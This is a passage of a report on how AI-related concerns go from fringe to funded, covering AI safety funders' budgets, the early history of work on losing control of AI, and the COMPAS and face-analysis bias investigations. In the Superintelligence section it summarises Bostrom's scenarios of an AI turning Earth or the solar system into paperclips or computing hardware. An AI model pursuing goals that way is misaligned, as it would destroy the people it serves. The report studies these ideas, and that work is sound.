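# How AI-related concerns move from fringe to funded

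## What counts as fringe, what counts as funded, and who pays

Concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) range from biased hiring software to the possibility that people lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Some now have research institutes, yearly grant rounds and whole careers devoted to them, while others still have only a handful of advocates or have faded. Work on the most extreme risks began in the 2000s with modest gifts from a small group of private donors, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The main funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, expect to give a total of nearly $2 billion in 2026.

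### Stages and markers

A concern is fringe when a few people argue for it in writing but it has no dedicated organisation and almost no money. A funded field has several organisations, paid posts and recurring grants. A self-sustaining field would survive the loss of any one funder or small group of people. A field with plenty of money may still not be self-sustaining if one foundation supplies most of it.

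Nobody announces the day on which a concern stops being fringe, so dating the change takes markers that leave a trace in job pages, grant databases and annual reports:

- **First full-time post.** From this date somebody can earn a living by working on the problem and nothing else.
- **First grant above $1 million.** This is enough to pay a small team, where earlier grants paid for one researcher or a workshop.
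- **$10 million in total.** At this point, counting all grants so far, a concern becomes a funded field.
- **Second independent funder.** Applicants whom one funder rejects now have somewhere else to go, which is a first step towards a self-sustaining field.

The $10 million line is a convention, and it has become much easier to cross. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, so $10 million was about 6% of that year's commitments. The 2026 total is heading past $1 billion, which makes $10 million 1% or less. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking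 to its founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. A single request for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply for grants on a stated subject, can now be that large too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. For recent cases, recurring grants and a second funder are therefore better signs that a concern is funded than the total amount.

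Grant records are also less complete than they look. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that itself makes grants, notes that Coefficient's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for the alignment research organisation Resolution. The 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants. A marker date taken from such a database could easily be wrong by some months. Company spending is even harder to track. A subject that develops inside an AI company may have many full-time researchers before it receives any outside grant, so the first full-time research post is a better guide in such cases than the first million dollars in grants.

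### Six tipping events

People who explain how a concern became a field usually credit one or more of six events. Each has a plausible mechanism behind it.

- **A landmark text** is a book, paper or report that later entrants and funders cite as their reason for taking the concern seriously. It can persuade people its author never meets.
- **A dedicated organisation** can receive money, hire staff and sign a lease. An idea can do none of this.
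- **A champion** is a person with authority over a large budget who argues for the concern inside the funder, and who can release the money.
- **Hiring by a frontier laboratory**, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, confers legitimacy on a subject that outsiders may have thought eccentric.
- **A career listing** puts the problem on a public list of recommended career choices, chiefly that of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It supplies people.
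- **A triggering event** is an outside occurrence, such as a product launch, a scandal or a lawsuit, that suddenly raises attention. It supplies urgency.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The post has every reason to make the job sound important, but the estimate fits how Coefficient now works, since a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Grants totaling $30 million, three times the $10 million marker, can therefore depend on what one champion, even a new employee, finds convincing.

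The order of events can mislead about what caused what. Coefficient considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist, and in September 2026 it opened a call for founders, Project Tailwind, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. When an organisation starts this way, the funder's decision leads to its founding, even though the public record will show a founding date followed by grants. A funder may also pay for a report that later becomes widely cited. The six events also tend to happen close together, because the same few people write the text, found the institute and know the grantmaker.

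### Effective altruism and the main funders

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety have come through effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and careers where they do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff trace the movement to three interests that came together in Oxford: clearer reasoning, more efficient charity and the long-run future of civilisation. Its followers compared causes by expected good per dollar and were willing to consider harms that had not happened yet. Donors who gave only where damage was already visible would have had little reason to fund work on superhuman AI in 2010.

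Coefficient came out of the same circles. It began as GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at about $7 billion across all causes. By TNW's account, the early staff's sympathy for effective altruism put the organisation years ahead on AI safety but also made it a target. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, now says the movement's name has "a lot of baggage". His *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

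Manifund's figures for AI safety alone, as of 1 November 2026, run as follows.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Coefficient's own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a page Longview has removed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Macroscopic's own upper limit |
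| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, one round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Mixed, several of them estimates |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because a few of these funders give to one another. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%.

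Coefficient's own count for 2025 is $351 million, lower than Manifund's because it covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while Manifund adds up everything in two public funds. The $1 billion for 2026 is a sum of commitments, and some of the big ones run for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is due more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due $68 million over three. TNW reports that Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities. If the other half all went to AI, nothing would be left for biosecurity or farm animals, which Coefficient also funds, so the AI total probably includes money to be paid in later years. The cash reaching AI safety groups in 2026 is likely to be well under $1 billion.

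Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them. The first edition of the digest, *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), estimated Longview's 2026 total at about $350 million. It doubled the rise in a running total on Longview's website, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund has since switched to $200 million, a target once given in Longview's hiring materials, but either number could be badly wrong. Longview itself now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

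The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Manifund counts none of those grants as AI safety. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that more than $130 million in grants were close to completion. Model safety shares this money with biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The $250 million is therefore a guess, and only part of the programme it describes concerns the behaviour of AI models.

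Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, focuses on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Its $100 million limit also covers work outside AI, including animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, also founded in 2019, started as a vehicle for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It has recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants for 2026, the firmest figure of the group for that year, with three small rounds still to come.

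The table does not include governments. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, runs a research fund of over £27 million, to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies also contributed. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. These programmes are much smaller than Coefficient's, but the figures exclude what governments spend on their own testing staff.

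### How many independent funders are there?

A list of funders overstates the number of separate fortunes behind them. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund and supplied $29.0 million of its main round, while Tallinn supplied $34.1 million. Both also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that chooses grants in a similar way. A group with money from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons could name three funders and still depend heavily on Moskovitz and his wife. Applying the marker of a second independent funder therefore requires tracing the money to its source.

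Some organisations still do well by that stricter standard. The research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists backers including Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences (funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt), and a fund supported by an association of AI companies. Losing any one of them would hurt the group but would not necessarily close it.

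AI safety's separate funders could still lose much of their wealth at the same time. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how the field would fare if the leading AI companies lost something like 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost by definition tied to OpenAI. One person he consulted put the chance of such a fall above 10%, but this is only an informed guess. The next large source of money would increase the exposure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, the Associated Press reported in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It is unknown how much of that will go to AI safety.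 Having five funders instead of one makes the field less vulnerable to a donor changing their mind, but hardly less vulnerable to a crash if all five hold AI shares.

The first edition of Manifund's digest also reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's growing fame had brought in little money from new donors. That has begun to change slightly. The German investor Jan Beckers, whose foundation has made grants since 2023, committed €50 million in September 2026. But most of the rise in giving still comes from long-time supporters giving more, which matters for anyone using past grants to forecast the next funded concern.

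### Which concerns to compare

This report follows six routes to funding, each led by a different event or mix of events. Fear of losing control of AI started with small institutes and their writings. Algorithmic bias and harm from chatbots reached funders through journalism and lawsuits. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, grew through the work of staff at AI laboratories, and tests for dangerous capabilities drew in governments. A few donors gave early funding to both cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together, and AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems can be harmed. For AI-enabled seizures of power, reports and career advice came before the large grants.

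Algorithmic bias is also included because it developed mainly outside effective altruism. Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics as a separate movement, rooted in computing ethics and the social sciences, with an unusual record of getting governments' attention. They warn, though, that any neat division between AI ethics and AI safety misdescribes many of the people involved. Checking whether the same events mattered for algorithmic bias may help show whether the pattern applies to how concerns gain funding in general or only reflects the habits of one community and its donors.

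Concerns that stalled belong in the comparison too. Even if every funded field had a landmark text, that would mean little if the failed concerns had equally good ones, and someone who studied only the successes would never find out. Including failures reduces this selection bias but can't eliminate it, because a failed concern can be counted only if it left a written record, such as an essay or a grant application.

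## The risk of losing control of AI, from the first institutes to 2017

Fear of losing control of AI is the usual example of how a fringe concern gets funded. For about 15 years its advocates had very little money. Then Elon Musk gave $10 million in January 2015, and by March 2017 one foundation was willing to give a single organisation $30 million over the same fear.

### The years with almost no money

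Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and later retreated from research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity, including AI. Both groups worried about the value alignment problem. They thought a very powerful AI system would not share human values by default, so somebody had to work out beforehand how to give it suitable goals.

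The Singularity Institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080, and a theft that year cost it $118,803. Both figures come from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Funding had improved a little by 2014. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts FHI's annual budget at about $1 million and MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557. MIRI regarded a donation of roughly $525,000 in 2013 as an outlier.

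People could therefore work full-time on the problem long before anyone made a million-dollar grant for it. Total spending may have come close to $10 million before 2015 if all of FHI's work counts, but FHI also studied other dangers. The total first clearly passed $10 million with Musk's gift.

Most AI researchers ignored the institutes instead of arguing with them. When Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning, he gathered that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the risk of losing control of AI, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious. As he understood it, they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In his 2016 retrospective, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he attributes this to the fact that no academic field was responsible for the problem. He argues that it mixed technical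 and social questions and had little to do with what AI systems were doing at the time, so computer scientists lost nothing by ignoring it.

The advocates made their own case less convincing. Karnofsky recalls that MIRI's staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI well before anyone else. The research programme was still rough in October 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a strategy meeting that month (2013), Yudkowsky listed his next task as describing the open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

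### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, and he found it fascinating. In a blog post (GiveWell, 2010), he called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed the subject off. He still didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good use of a donor's money. In 2011 he discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer and a major donor to the institute. Tallinn cited a Google developer who had told a conference that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". GiveWell published the exchange (GiveWell, 2011).

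Tallinn did not persuade Karnofsky, whose 2012 critique sets out three objections to the institute's reasoning. The first is that its plan was itself dangerous. The institute wanted a theory that would guarantee a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit human wishes. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an AI built on such a theory, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages. He noted that cryptographers keep finding holes in schemes that came with a proof of security.

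His second objection became the best known. Karnofsky distinguished between a tool, which works out the action that would best serve some aim and shows it to a person, and an agent, which carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no incentive to mislead the driver. Nearly all software worked this way, so he expected advanced AI to do so too, and he complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent. If he was right, people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI, including help with making agents safe, without first solving the alignment problem.

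He also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. It depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence, and he saw a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Karnofsky criticised the theft, the low rate of publication, an unproven belief in its superior rationality and, above all, a lack of impressive endorsements. He had heard two well-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, speak, and both seemed to disagree with the institute's views. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation, and noted that the institute's leaders did too.

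In the same post, Karnofsky still called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that committed donors put their money into a fund and wait for better organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. He thought others were mistaken, including the one about tools, but granted that the institute had not answered them in clear writing. Advocates could also learn from the critique that expert endorsement would change a funder's mind, since Karnofsky believed that people with relevant expertise would be willing to endorse the argument if it were sound.

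### What *Superintelligence* added

Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014 and spoke to three senior computer scientists that spring, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook. In June Karnofsky wrote that researchers' inactivity probably did not mean that inaction was justified. If it was not justified, he hoped to make the cause a priority. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July.

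The book argues that AI could go very quickly from human-level to far more intelligent, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent with the wrong objectives. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a system that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. In another, a system asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Each system would be pursuing exactly the goal its designers had given it, without having misunderstood what people meant. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including those people need to live.

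Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers in August 2014. Russell agreed in print that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in machine learning told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which meant the experts did not already have a rebuttal.

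Critics responded to Bostrom's book in a discussion on the website Edge.org, and Open Philanthropy found their arguments largely unconvincing. Some argued against the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines having either. Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher used anything like his distinction between tools and agents. He gave these responses more weight than they deserved, because busy scientists writing short comments for a website may not give their best arguments. But he had assumed for years that strong counterarguments existed somewhere, and a bestselling book on the subject had not prompted anyone to make them.

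The book's main contribution was to get experts to respond. It was written by an Oxford philosopher and published by a major academic press, so experts could discuss its argument without embarrassment, and a funder following the discussion could see what they said.

### January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run group in Boston, brought many of these people together at a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led FLI, and Tallinn was a co-founder. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation when it heard about the planned conference, and it sent representatives. Their reports convinced Karnofsky that he had been wrong about hidden counterarguments.

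An open letter then called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Prominent machine learning researchers, other scientists and technology entrepreneurs signed it. The letter was broad enough for nearly anyone to sign, and loss of control appeared only in an accompanying document on research priorities, as one item among many. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how many signatories meant to support work on that problem. It reasoned that if they did, the risk deserved more attention, and if they had signed without thinking about it, well-placed experts were failing to examine the question, which was also worrying. This reasoning counted the letter in favour of the concern whatever the signatories had meant, so the letter is poor evidence of what researchers believed. It did make the subject safer for them to discuss.

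Soon after the conference, Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for a worldwide research programme. FLI then issued a request for proposals, offering about $6 million in the first round. Applicants could seek funding for a research project or a new centre on AI policy and forecasting. Possible topics included proving that software meets its specification, the law on autonomous vehicles, and the future of employment.

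Researchers submitted about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, about 16 times the money available. The response shows that many academics would work on AI safety if paid. It is weaker evidence of how many feared losing control of AI, since applicants could propose projects on almost any problem AI might cause.

On 1 July 2015, FLI announced 37 grant winners, who shared about $7 million, an average of just under $200,000 each. Three projects aimed to have AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant for systems that explain their decisions, and Heather Roff received one for a study of human control over weapons. MIRI and a new policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge also received grants. Part of the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, although *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make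 artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) described it all as Musk's.

### Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the foundation added $1,186,000. The foundation had made AI risk a priority in March and followed the competition closely from the start. Howie Lempel, a programme officer, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then a Baidu researcher and adviser to the foundation, who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded.

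Part of the problem was that Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not use the full sum if it chose any projects that lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money covered the shortfall.

The foundation also cared about the competition itself, the first set of grants openly meant to draw mainstream academics into AI safety. It feared that good researchers who were rejected might permanently lose interest in the field. It was not confident about which research would prove useful, and wanted experts from varied backgrounds to try different approaches.

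It also published its concerns that the research might achieve nothing, that the attention might provoke premature regulation, and that some winners would probably have found money elsewhere. It had counted fewer very strong proposals than FLI's early estimate implied. Some good applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the awards were small for the effort involved. This may be one reason deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

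The same page discloses personal ties among the people involved. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work at GiveWell, and his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. An outside panel chose the winners, which limited the effect of these ties on individual awards but not on the choice of AI risk as a cause.

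### How the funder changed its mind

In a cause report published later in 2015, Open Philanthropy called the argument for loss of control "highly speculative" and left open whether AI tools might come before AI agents. It still argued for action because the risks were plausible, the stakes were extremely large and very few people were working on them.

Musk's gift nearly weakened that case, because Open Philanthropy looks for causes that other donors neglect. Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had convinced everyone else too. But Musk soon turned his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit research company in December 2015, and a survey of the field found no other private funder of similar size. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Karnofsky announced that the cause would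 be a major priority for the year and would get more senior staff time than any other.

By then he also thought the issue was more urgent. He estimated at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this estimate "felt very bold at the time".

Before committing, the foundation asked 35 AI researchers to talk confidentially, and 25 did. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of the researchers who had a view were broadly supportive. But several prominent researchers it suspected were very sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Karnofsky listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations.

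In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) describes going from sceptic to advocate and calls this change a major factor in the foundation's decision to work on AI risk. In the longer retrospective, he names the reception of *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence on him and Puerto Rico as another major one. He also credits advances in machine learning, a better-run MIRI and his growing respect for effective altruists. He thought friendships had only a minor influence.

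Karnofsky also changed how he would judge other unusual ideas. He was now less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsements as a sign that an argument was wrong, and more likely to give weight to arguments that effective altruists were taking seriously. The people worried about AI had waited eight years for him to be satisfied about the experts, but later concerns from the same circle would face a lower bar.

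### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Russell was the kind of expert whose absence had bothered Karnofsky in 2012. Open Philanthropy (2016) committed $5,555,550 over five years to his new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The foundation considered him more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of his rank. Its research on how new fields grow also suggested that successful philanthropists often funded academic centres. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but the foundation understood that he would not announce a centre without much more funding.

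Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, the charity that had spent longest on the problem, $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). MIRI's first grant came a year after those to the academics in FLI's competition and was less than a tenth the size of Russell's.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
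|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More projects in the research competition |
| 2016 | UC Berkeley (Russell) | $5,555,550 | New centre, five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support, three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | General support, three years |
| 2017 | UC Berkeley | $1,450,016 | AI safety research |

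The three 2017 grants in this table total $35.2 million, including the Berkeley award listed in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017). With smaller grants, the foundation probably awarded about $43 million for technical safety that year, up from $1.2 million in 2015. Most of the increase came from the OpenAI grant, which paid out $10 million a year, so the field received much less new money in 2017 than the total awarded.

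Whether the OpenAI grant was safety funding is also debatable, because most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership rather than from what the money bought. Under the partnership, Karnofsky would join the board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance with one other director. The foundation thought that if powerful AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied risks. It also hoped that a leading laboratory's involvement would give safety research more legitimacy and its researchers better careers.

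Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, objected to the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He counted it as larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI was getting an endorsement more than money, because a respected safety funder was now publicly backing a company that built AI. According to the grant page, two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in Karnofsky's house, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

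A few other sources of money appeared in 2017. *Timeline of AI safety* mentions donors to MIRI who had grown rich from cryptocurrency, a new grant programme with money from Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled gifts from effective altruists. The concern had become a funded field, but it was still far from self-sustaining because no other donor gave nearly as much as Open Philanthropy.

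### The book, the donor, deep learning or personal contact

*Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, turned a tentative interest among funders into conviction. Musk made his gift six months later, and Karnofsky gives the book's reception more credit than anything else. But Open Philanthropy had started its investigation in January 2014 and was leaning towards action in June, before the book came out. MIRI had also been making much the same argument for years, so the book's effect depended partly on who wrote it and who replied.

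Musk sped up funding for the field in 2015, but his involvement doesn't explain the funding that followed in 2016 and 2017. His $10 million was the first serious money, and without it there would have been no competition for Open Philanthropy to join. The foundation gave far more after he had moved on to OpenAI, partly because his departure left the field short of donors.

Progress in deep learning only partly explains this early funding. It should have moved many funders at once, along with the researchers closest to the technology, but Open Philanthropy found no other large private donor in 2016, and few of FLI's winners worked on deep learning. The grants also came years before chatbots made AI's abilities obvious to everyone. Progress did affect the one funder that was already paying attention. It undermined Karnofsky's hope for transparent tools, since deep learning systems are hard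 to inspect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, also seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Progress shortened his estimate of the time left too, which probably made the later grants bigger.

The first big foundation to act was one whose staff already knew the advocates, as years of personal contact would predict. But contact explains the timing poorly. Karnofsky met the advocates in 2007, published a long attack on their main organisation in 2012 and recommended no grant until 2015. Nor did the oldest acquaintances get the most money, as MIRI's treatment shows. Contact did keep the question open. Karnofsky could not quite dismiss the argument and his friends kept returning to it, so he was looking for evidence when it arrived in 2014, while other foundations had no reason to notice it.

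Personal contact probably mattered more than he acknowledged. The evidence for the book's influence comes largely from his own memory, and people tend to remember the arguments that persuaded them better than the people they spent time with. The disclosures of 2015 and 2017 describe a funder and a field whose members shared houses, advisers and former employers. Judging by the dates alone, personal contact most likely determined which foundation would act, the book and the conference determined when, and progress in AI influenced how much it gave.

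80,000 Hours ranked AI first among the world's problems from 2016, after Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's first grant, so its career advice came too late to have started the funding. The ranking may well have helped fill the jobs that the new money created.

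## Algorithmic bias and chatbot harm, raised by reporting and lawsuits

Algorithmic bias occurs when some software treats one group of people worse than another, for example by overestimating the danger that black defendants pose. Journalists and academics who worried about bias could test software that courts and companies were already using, and could name people it had assessed wrongly, whereas Karnofsky spent eight years weighing arguments about AI systems that nobody had built.

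Few of the people concerned about algorithmic bias had links to effective altruism, and they had raised the issue long before it attracted major funding. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a paper on bias in computer systems in 1996. In 2014, computer scientists began a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning, and a coalition of American civil-rights groups issued principles for the use of big data. The first large fund for AI ethics came in 2017, some months after a news investigation made the problem widely known.

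### Risk scores in Florida

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions. None asks about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* begins with two thefts. Brisha Borden, who is black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when he took $86.35 worth of tools from a shop. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

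The scores could also lengthen a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower in Wisconsin, and his lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

Two misjudged theft cases prove little about a program used on thousands of people, so the reporters also collected data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a public records request for the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept those scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth, which gave them two full years of records for 7,214 people. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new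 arrest within two years as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the unequal errors in the top two rows. It also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and gender with similar criminal histories and later offending.

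Northpointe, now trading as equivant, relied on the bottom row, arguing that a score is fair if it corresponds to the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It also complained that one of the reporters' methods made COMPAS look less accurate than it was. ProPublica replied that it had used the most complete data the method allowed.

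The two sides did not disagree about how COMPAS performed. As *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) recounts, academics later showed that their two standards of fairness are mathematically incompatible. The conflict appears whenever a tool makes mistakes and the groups have different rates of new arrests. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *V* the share of its higher-risk members arrested again, and *T* the share of those arrested again whom the tool had rated higher risk. The false alarm rate *F*, the share of people not arrested again whom the tool had rated higher risk, is then:

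*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

In ProPublica's data, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Suppose that in both groups, exactly 60% of the people a tool rated high-risk were arrested again, and the tool had rated exactly 60% of the people arrested again as high-risk. Its ratings would be equally reliable for each group, but it would still give false alarms for about 42% of the black defendants who were not arrested again and only 26% of the white ones, entirely because the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

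The formula does not show which standard a court should prefer. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about false alarms, while a judge wants the same score to mean the same thing for everybody. Another problem is that *p* counts arrests, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between the groups reflects policing rather than crime.

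ProPublica published its data, so anyone could join the argument, including people who thought the reporters were wrong. *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, a set of university course notes, credits the investigation's simple message and public data with significantly speeding up research on fairness. Theorists also gained a well-defined puzzle, which early AI safety advocates had struggled to offer computer scientists.

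### Faces that software misread

*Gender Shades* (2018) did something similar for face analysis. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, suspected that companies overstated the accuracy of programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so a program could score well overall while often failing on dark-skinned women.

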